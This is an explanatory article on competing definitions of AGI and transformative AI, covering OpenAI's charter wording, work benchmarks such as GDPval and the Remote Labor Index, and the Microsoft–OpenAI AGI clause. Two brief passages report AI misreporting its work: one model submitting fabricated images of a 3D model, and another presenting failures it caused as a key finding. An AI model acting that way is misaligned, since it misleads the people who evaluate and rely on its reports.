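# Impact-based and efficiency-based definitions of AGI and transformative AI

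## What a definition of AGI can measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, programs that each do one job, such as filtering spam or playing chess. The term dates from 1997, but researchers, companies and legislators have not agreed on its exact meaning. Some define it by a list of abilities, others by speed of learning, and others by an effect on work, profits or growth. A related term, transformative AI, is defined entirely by effects. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

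A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by others. Suppose a company trains an office assistant called Clerk on hundreds of millions of documents, after which it prepares tax returns, drafts contracts, translates reports and writes software as well as a skilled professional. The company then gives Clerk the tax code of an unfamiliar country and twenty worked returns. A human accountant given the same material becomes competent within a week, but Clerk makes gross errors until the company supplies fifty thousand worked returns. Meanwhile, most countries require a licensed person to prepare a return, and few firms have reorganised their offices around the product. Two years after launch, statisticians can find no effect of Clerk on employment or national output.

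A capability definition lists tasks or abilities a system must master, regardless of their economic effect or how the system learned them. Clerk qualifies if the list consists of office work. Under an efficiency definition, a system qualifies if it learns new skills from as little experience as a person needs. Clerk fails because it needed 2,500 times as many examples as the accountant. Under an impact-based definition, a system qualifies because of its actual or potential effect on work, profits or the economy. Clerk has had almost no effect so far, though it might have a large one if the licensing rules changed. A system that could learn any trade in an afternoon but had never been used outside the laboratory would pass the efficiency test and fail any test of actual economic impact.

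In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) group definitions differently, by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They treat whether a system acquires new skills as people do as a question about its internals. Efficiency definitions address that question through behaviour, by measuring how much experience the system needed, so they fit partly into two of these groups.

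The most detailed recent capability scheme is Google DeepMind's, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to test a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. Because they would test the whole product, including its tools, the score would depend partly on the harness, the software around a model during a test that controls what information the model receives and retains and what actions it can take. They concede that this is awkward, because it resembles concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

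### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A capability test can include learning as one of the ten faculties, whereas a test based on an efficiency definition measures only learning. This difference reflects an older distinction in psychology between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person already has, and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with something new.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traces the same split through the history of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A rival definition, paraphrased from his contemporary John McCarthy, describes AI as making machines perform tasks they have never seen and nobody has prepared them for. Clerk meets Minsky's definition but fails McCarthy's when given the unfamiliar tax code.

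Chollet's argument for the second view starts from chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could presumably have used that ability to learn other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person, but not in a machine, because a programmer can write the skill in by hand or supply it through enormous quantities of training data. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in this way, and nobody can tell from a test score alone how much programming or data it took. Judging a system's capability therefore requires only its answers, but judging its efficiency also requires knowing what it was built with and how much it practised.

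Not everyone accepts that skill is such poor evidence. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that predicting the next word of a text is a special task. Doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that masters it can then attempt an open-ended set of other tasks. On this view, AGI arrived with the first large language models, even though they were clumsy. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, replies that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have been trained on far less text, and would still learn and reason better. The two mostly agree about what a language model can do, but disagree about whether the amount of text it was trained on should count against it.

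Whether task performance is a good measure depends in part on what the system is for. Chollet grants that it is a good measure when the task, as specified, is all anyone wants done. It is a bad one when the system must cope with situations its makers did not foresee. For example, how a tax-filing system learned matters to a firm that expects a new tax code every year, but not to a firm that files only domestic returns.

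Some definitions mention learning but not its efficiency. In 2015, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Clerk might meet that standard, since it eventually learned the foreign code. It would fail Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns.

### Potential and realised impact

Impact-based definitions can refer to potential impact, which is what a system would do if people used it wherever it was profitable, or to realised impact, which is what it has done. Potential impact becomes realised impact through diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and institutions.

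In *Levels of AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that no definition of AGI should require deployment. They review nine earlier definitions and draw six principles from them, the fourth of which is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Their example is a definition based on replacing labour. If a system must already have replaced a certain share of workers, nobody can declare it AGI until employers have put it to work, but if it only has to be capable of replacing them, a demonstration is enough.

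They have several reasons for preferring the second. Deployment faces non-technical hurdles, since law, social acceptance, ethics and safety can each keep a capable system out of use. Under a deployment-based definition, Clerk would move closer to being an AGI if parliament repealed the licensing rule, even if its code did not change. People may also build an AGI and choose not to let it act on its own. Finally, some of the most important abilities are dangerous, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, and evaluators can measure these in a sealed test environment if the definition does not require use in the open world.

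A system's potential can be hard to observe. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at "Expert" level, better than at least 90% of skilled adults, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice because most users could not write the prompts that drew out its best work. They therefore want benchmarks that reflect deployed performance, even though their definition does not require deployment.

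Kapoor and Narayanan argue that whether AI outperforms people at most paid work is a fact about the state of the world, and that testing a system for it in a laboratory is a category error. For example, they say an AI system cannot do a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which society should refuse to allow however capable the system is. They add that nobody will know whether AI could have automated the work until it has spread everywhere, because no test environment reproduces the complexity of a real workplace.

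The medical example shows that the need for permission can hold back a capable system, but Morris and colleagues wanted to keep that hurdle out of the definition. The point about test environments is stronger. A claim of potential impact is a prediction about how a system would perform across thousands of workplaces, and it is only as reliable as the tests it is based on.

Dependence on deployment may even be useful for some purposes. In the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposes forecasting a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply and robots they run on, that could keep copying itself if every human died. AI systems might be capable of this but not qualify because people still controlled the power plants. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage in a forecasting target. Cotra expects AI companies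 and chip makers to automate their operations as soon as they can, so the forecast will reveal a real disagreement about the future with anyone who expects a long delay.

### The definition of 1997

Definitions based on practical use are as old as the term AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper discusses the arms race that new technology might set off. It describes AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human thinking.

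Gubrud's argument depended mainly on the last condition. Gubrud observes that people limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit and leave a war machine able to run without delay or resistance. Gubrud therefore cared whether a system could take over tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and did not require it to be conscious. Morris and colleagues fault the definition for its comparison with the brain, which they read as a demand about inner workings, but Gubrud says in the sentence after the definition that such systems need not be modelled on the brain. The word "usable" also makes this a definition based on potential impact, since a system that could run a factory without people would meet it even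 if the factory still employed them.

Learning became part of the definition soon afterwards. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. In the book, published in 2007 with Cassio Pennachin as co-editor, the goal was systems that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. OpenAI's 2018 charter again defined AGI by its practical use, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

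### The AI effect

People tend to stop counting an achievement as intelligence once machines manage it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how, each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, critics answered that this was not thinking. Many in the field see this as goalpost shifting, which means changing the standard for success after a system has met it or is about to. Chollet thinks the charge is partly mistaken. In his view, the critics had assumed, from their experience of people, that only a general intelligence could play chess well. When a chess program turned out to be good at nothing else, they learned that this assumption was false, so they were entitled to drop the test.

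Much of the appeal of defining AGI by outcomes is that a standard based on judgements about what thinking is will stay open to revision. People can agree that a program runs a factory even if they disagree about whether it really thinks. Morris and colleagues credit OpenAI's wording with two strengths: it applies regardless of how a system works inside, and economic value offers something to measure. Cotra makes a related argument that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" can mean very different things to different readers, whereas a description of what would happen in the world leaves less room for interpretation.

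### What rests on the choice

While AI was far from meeting any of these standards, the differences between them mattered little in practice. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point* (2026), points out that if machines had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they might have met every definition at about the same time. Progress has instead been jagged, with systems far above human level at some things and below it at others, so AI may meet one definition years before it meets the next.

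Money, forecasts and law already depend on how AGI is defined. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* (2025) lists, among economic definitions, a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which press reports attributed to an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity" uses a narrow capability definition based on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. The forecast therefore does not predict when mass unemployment will occur.

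Legislators have sometimes left AGI undefined. Section 1535 of the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), the annual defence act that the U.S. Congress passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee must draw up policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study whether adversaries are pursuing it, and report by the end of January 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. An earlier Senate bill, reproduced on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, had defined it as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee therefore has to choose a definition, and its choice may affect whether it plans for systems already close at hand, if it chooses broad ability, or for something further off, if it chooses human-like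 efficiency in learning.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI companies have promised AGI within a few years and that their valuations may rest partly on that promise, so they have strong incentives to declare some system to be AGI. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its Astra model on September 3, 2026. Goertzel, who had been using the model, told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark.

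Even agreeing on a single wording does not end such disputes. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's charter definition, or came close enough. Cotra disagreed, answering that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

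## AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, a short statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and makes it the company's mission to ensure that such systems benefit everyone. One of the charter's safety commitments also depends on this definition. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

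Applying that promise requires knowing what would count as success, but OpenAI named neither a test nor a judge. This became a practical problem once the company signed a contract with Microsoft in which some terms depended on AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. In *Our principles*, published by chief executive Sam Altman in April 2026, the company says that it is prepared to update its positions as it learns more. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), described the new principles as less concerned with a future AGI and more with the present.

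### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, had proposed a similar standard in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. The best-known standard at the time was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Nilsson wanted to replace it with an "employment test", which a program passes if it can do the jobs that people do for pay. Researchers could measure progress as the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system that cannot do physical work could not do all of them.

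In *What is AGI?* (2013), the research non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the employment test more demanding than a "robot college student" test, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes and earns a degree. The employment test can cover thousands of jobs, more than any one person could do, whereas a student has to master only one course of study.

Nilsson's test is easier than OpenAI's definition in one respect, because a machine need only do a job acceptably, not better than a person. It is harder in another, because Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of those thousands of jobs, and argued against building a special program for each. OpenAI's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, so on a literal reading a thousand specialised programs could satisfy it together, even if none could do another's job.

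### What the wording leaves open

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that works only under constant direction, but it doesn't specify how much supervision is allowed. If a system drafts a company's contracts and a lawyer reads every clause before they go out, the company still needs the lawyer. But employers supervise people too, and a trainee whose drafts a partner checks is still doing a job. One workable reading is that the system should need no more supervision than a person in the same job. Researchers who test AI on paid work often set a stricter condition, requiring the system to go from the brief to the finished product without human correction.

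"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured all three on a benchmark of professional tasks that they built at OpenAI. A human expert took 404 minutes per task on average, at a cost of $361. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was 90 times as fast and 474 times as cheap, but its win rate against the expert's work was only 39%. A firm that wants expert quality therefore has to pay somebody to review the model's output, and to do the task again when the output is not good enough. Under that arrangement the expected time per task is

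*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the reviewer's time, *H* the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and *w* the model's win rate. Review took 109 minutes on average, so for GPT-5 the total is roughly 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The ninety-fold advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.12 in speed and 1.18 in cost. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the factor for speed is 0.87, meaning that the expert would have finished sooner without it. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out the time that firms spend reviewing human work.

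OpenAI does not specify which humans a system must outperform. Most adults cannot prepare a company's accounts or design a bridge, so a system could outperform the average adult at nearly every skilled job and still do worse than every professional in those jobs. Benchmarks of paid work usually compare AI with professionals.

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. In a hypothetical town of 100 people who all work the same hours, 60 are cleaners and carers who earn $15 an hour, and 40 are lawyers and programmers who earn $60. A system that can do everything the lawyers and programmers do covers 40% of the town's hours but 73% of its wages. If the system can do nine-tenths of the tasks in each of those 40 jobs, but cannot appear in court or meet a client, it can do most of the tasks but cannot fully do any of the jobs.

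On an ordinary reading, "economically valuable work" includes physical labour such as roofing, since people pay for it. Yet most attempts to test the definition leave physical labour out, which makes the standard much easier to meet. The phrase also seems to exclude unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, although people pay nurseries for the same care.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, settled several of these choices in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform as well as a human professional, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. The year is fixed because automation changes what work is worth. AI that reaches 100% is AGI. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows to the AI and could do so within a year if they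 made it a priority. The measure excludes physical labour and concerns potential rather than actual impact.

### The farm-machinery objection

Suppose a country has 100 workers. Sixty farm, and their harvest is worth 60. The other forty produce everything else, worth 40. Engineers then build machines that do all the farm work. The harvest doubles, but the price of food falls to one-fifteenth of what it was, so the harvest is now worth only 8. The sixty former farmers take up other work. New tools and methods make each of the 100 workers nearly four times as productive as the original forty were, and together they produce goods and services worth 392.

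| | Before the machines | After the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Value of farming | 60 | 8 |
| Value of everything else | 40 | 392 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |
| Farming's share | 60% | 2% |

Whether the machines "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" depends on the task basket, the fixed list of tasks and weights used to calculate the percentage. They do most of the work (60%) in the old basket but only 2% in the new economy, where every adult still has a job. Farming changed in a similar way, though more slowly, and without machines that anyone considers generally intelligent. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than one in fifty do now, because machinery, fertiliser and better seed let a few people feed the rest.

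Davidson's remedy is to freeze the basket, which gives forecasters a stable target and keeps a system's score from falling merely because its success has made the work cheap. But the result depends on the year chosen. With weights from 1800, farm machinery alone would get most of the way to the charter's threshold, and a basket from 2020 gives no weight to jobs that appeared later. This objection is strongest when a few similar activities dominate the basket and the threshold is only "most". Davidson requires 100% of cognitive tasks, which a machine as narrow as a harvester could not come near.

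The alternative is to wait until workers have moved and prices have settled, and then ask whether the machines also outperform people at most of the work that is valuable by then. The farm machines fail this test, but a system that could learn the new jobs as well as the old ones would pass, so this version requires something closer to generality. Because it measures realised impact, nobody can run it in advance. It may also make a very capable system look unimpressive. If AI did 95% of today's tasks at almost no cost, people might spend most of their money on the remaining 5%, such as nursing or live performance, and AI would account for a small share of the value.

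Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects, suggest a way to narrow the gap between the two versions. They observe that the electronic calculator replaced the people whose job was to calculate, but could not do the work those people took up next. They think an AI that could do all current remote work, without merely having been fitted to the test projects, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. If they are right, a good enough score on a frozen basket is also evidence about the next basket. That evidence is weak if the system was trained separately on each kind of project, and the score alone does not show whether it was.

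The objection already affects how people interpret the benchmarks. When AI systems improved sharply on freelance projects in 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) compared the expansion of AI's capabilities with the expansion of human comparative advantage, meaning the range of work that people are still relatively better placed to do. A rising score on old projects measures only the expansion of AI's capabilities.

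### How researchers sample paid work

No benchmark covers the whole economy, so each depends on a sample. Patwardhan and colleagues used national statistics to choose theirs. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and from each sector chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations include many in finance, law, medicine and government, and together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A typical task has a request, some reference files and a product to deliver, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

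The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They dropped categories that involved physical labour, took a long time to show results or produced work that was hard to inspect in a web browser. They paid experienced freelancers an average of $41 for copies of jobs they had already completed for clients, with the brief and input files. After discarding unsuitable jobs and adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

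GDPval matches the charter's wording more closely because its occupations reflect where wages go. The Index contains jobs that clients paid for, but these reflect what clients outsource to freelancers and don't cover any occupation in full.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls it a mistake to choose a benchmark's domains by their share of GDP. It argues that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks cannot justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection is sensible for someone deciding which frontier model to buy, but it cannot show whether AI outperforms people at *most* valuable work, because the designers chose the fields where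 they expect AI to matter most.

### Who judges, and what counts as a pass

For GDPval, experts in the relevant occupation compare finished products without being told which came from a person. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's product as good as or better than the professional's. Because ties count as successes, a high score can mean that the AI matches professionals rather than outperforms them. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that the blinding was imperfect, because the models have recognisable styles and xAI's model Grok occasionally named itself.

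The pass mark on the Index is similar. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes but found that work, especially design work, could meet every listed requirement and still fall below professional standards. Their evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because nearly every product failed at the time and many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

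Human judges are expensive, and in 2026 the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the AI judges ranked the systems in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three. In one modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fabricated images of its 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. Checking such work requires the same skills as doing it, so an AI judge tends to miss an AI worker's faults.

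### Scores up to November 2026

In the original GDPval study, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 when it announced the model in December 2025. By this measure, AI passed the definition's threshold of "most" within a few months of the benchmark's release.

In October 2025, the best AI succeeded at almost half of GDPval's tasks, but the best agent on the Index completed only 2.5% of its projects. Length may explain part of the gap, since the median project on the Index took a person about twice as long as the median GDPval task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won less often on longer tasks, but according to 凤凰网, this pattern did not hold across the Index. The kind of work probably matters more. The early successes that Mazeika and colleagues describe were mostly in audio, images,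 writing and code for simple charts, while many failures came in work where an agent had to look at its own output and correct it, such as architecture or game design.

Scores on the Index then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
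| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Fable 5.2's score is for high effort. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), thinks the Index result alone establishes that the model can handle previously impossible tasks. He also notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 stays ahead on GDPval-AA, a ranking that uses GDPval's tasks. Which model is better at "economically valuable work" therefore depends on which sample of that work is tested.

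Better models do not account for the whole rise. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #76*, that Fable 5's score suggested a more than fourfold gain in capability over eight months, but it was comparing runs with different harnesses. In 2025, a change of harness raised GPT-5's score from 0.8% to 1.7%. For the July 2026 run, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. They limited spending to $150 a project for Fable 5, whose output costs more, and $50 for the others. American export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects, but even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored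 14.6%, well ahead of the others.

The share of projects an AI completes can also differ from the share of the total value it earns. In October 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the same share of projects as each other, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more than Grok's. Mazeika and colleagues also propose measuring "autoflation", which is how much the cost of a fixed set of projects, like a statistician's fixed basket of groceries, falls when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable supplier for each. Suppose the set is a $900 house design and a $100 logo. If AI can produce the logo for $5 but fails at the house, it has automated half the projects but reduced the bill only from $1,000 to $905, an autoflation of 9.5%.

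If AI reaches "most" by improving a little at everything, it will be hard to notice when it gets there. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this pattern. For the study, experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how AI performed on over 6,000 tasks from the American government's database of occupations. AI mostly improved continuously and broadly, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The sample included only text-based tasks that language models could attempt, so the finding may not extend to visual projects like those on the Index, where the leading score more than doubled in four months.

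### AI at one real employer

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. The sample is much smaller than those in the other tests, but the testers know the requirements of the work very well. According to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

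In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. An employee who handed in such work would have had it rejected or sent back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart.

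The conclusion was the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

This test also has the farm-machinery problem. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt and Epoch had begun to automate that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for an employer who wants to know what staff still have to do, but if testers keep doing it, the score will measure only the remaining work and could stay low while AI takes over most of the original list.

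### Work that the samples leave out

The largest omission from all these benchmarks is physical work, such as nursing a patient, laying bricks or repairing a boiler. Even a perfect score on every one would not settle whether AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", as the charter's phrase is ordinarily understood.

Long jobs are also scarce. A few GDPval tasks take a person several weeks, and some projects on the Index took over 100 hours, but each starts with a brief and ends with a product. An employee who stays for five years learns which customers pay late and why the last reorganisation failed, and uses that knowledge in work that nobody wrote a brief for. Freelance projects are especially unrepresentative because a client has already separated them from the rest of the business and written down what is needed. GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan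 and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the context.

Much paid work has no clear deliverable. A manager who notices that two colleagues have stopped speaking, and moves one of them before a project suffers, produces nothing for a judge to compare. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring because it requires interaction with a client, and project management because it requires a team. They point out that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at both. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge, which workers cannot easily write down.

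Responsibility is even harder to sample. Somebody has to sign an audit or a prescription and answer for it if it is wrong, and an average score is a poor guide to whether an AI could take that role. When graders re-examined the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The benchmark counts every loss equally, but a single catastrophic error may matter more to an employer who is liable for the result than many pieces of acceptable but weaker work.

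The Index can also understate AI's economic impact, because a nearly correct project earns no credit, even if a freelancer could finish it in an hour instead of starting from nothing. A firm that had freelancers finish the AI's work might need far fewer of them while the AI's score stayed at zero.

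## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

In 2019, Microsoft agreed to fund OpenAI in return for a licence to use and sell the technology OpenAI built before it reached AGI. OpenAI could withhold later systems from Microsoft or offer them on different terms, so it stood to gain from declaring AGI early, at Microsoft's expense. A great deal of money therefore depended on what counted as AGI and who had the authority to declare it.

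The companies published summaries of their agreements but kept the contracts confidential. The publicly known details come from journalists, who relied on leaked documents and unnamed sources, and from filings and exhibits in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI.

### The 2019 licence

When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, it explained that it needed the money for computing power and that selling a product to cover the cost would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Fortune (2019) quoted Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". The arrangement let OpenAI raise money from Microsoft without promising it AGI, the focus of OpenAI's mission.

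The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. This is a capability definition, but the contract used an impact-based one. The agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, and according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition in OpenAI's charter is almost identical but uses the plural "systems". A collection of specialised programs would therefore satisfy the contract only if someone could argue that they formed a single system.

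In November 2023, CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reported that OpenAI's web page on its structure gave the board of its non-profit parent the final say on when the company had attained AGI. The page also confirmed that Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial terms did not extend to AGI, so their scope depended on a decision in which Microsoft had no vote.

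### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had added a financial test for AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors.

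OpenAI's for-profit arm capped investors' returns, and anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a summary of filings in the lawsuit, lists Microsoft's caps as $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on $2 billion invested in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion invested in 2023. These add up to $92 billion, close to the reported threshold, although the press accounts do not explain how OpenAI arrived at its figure. The largest cap also rises by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, five of them would raise it from $60 billion to about $149 billion. If the threshold followed the caps, the standard for AGI would have become harder to meet each year.

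Reports differ on how the financial test related to the older one. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, so that a system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate the returns. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes two separate triggers, a declaration by the board or a set level of profitability. An extra condition would have protected Microsoft against a hasty declaration, while a separate trigger could have let a very popular chatbot count as AGI without being able to do most jobs. The words "only when" in The Information's report favour reading the financial test as an extra condition.

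### Time horizons and booked profit

The reported wording does not include a deadline. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* offers only a guess about whether the $100 billion referred to annual profits.

Suppose a company builds a system that could earn $20 billion a year if customers used it wherever it was worthwhile, but they adopt it slowly. The company loses $8 billion in the first year, breaks even in the second, makes $6 billion in the third and $12 billion in the fourth, and makes $20 billion a year from the fifth year on.

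| Period counted | Profit the system could earn | Profit the company books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $20 billion (fails) | Loss of $8 billion (fails) |
| 5 years | $100 billion (passes) | $30 billion (fails) |
| 9 years | $180 billion (passes) | $110 billion (passes) |

If the definition counts potential profit over five years, the system is AGI as soon as the company finishes it. If the definition counts only booked profit, the system becomes AGI in its ninth year, even though nobody has improved it. If the definition requires $100 billion in profit in a single year, the system never qualifies.

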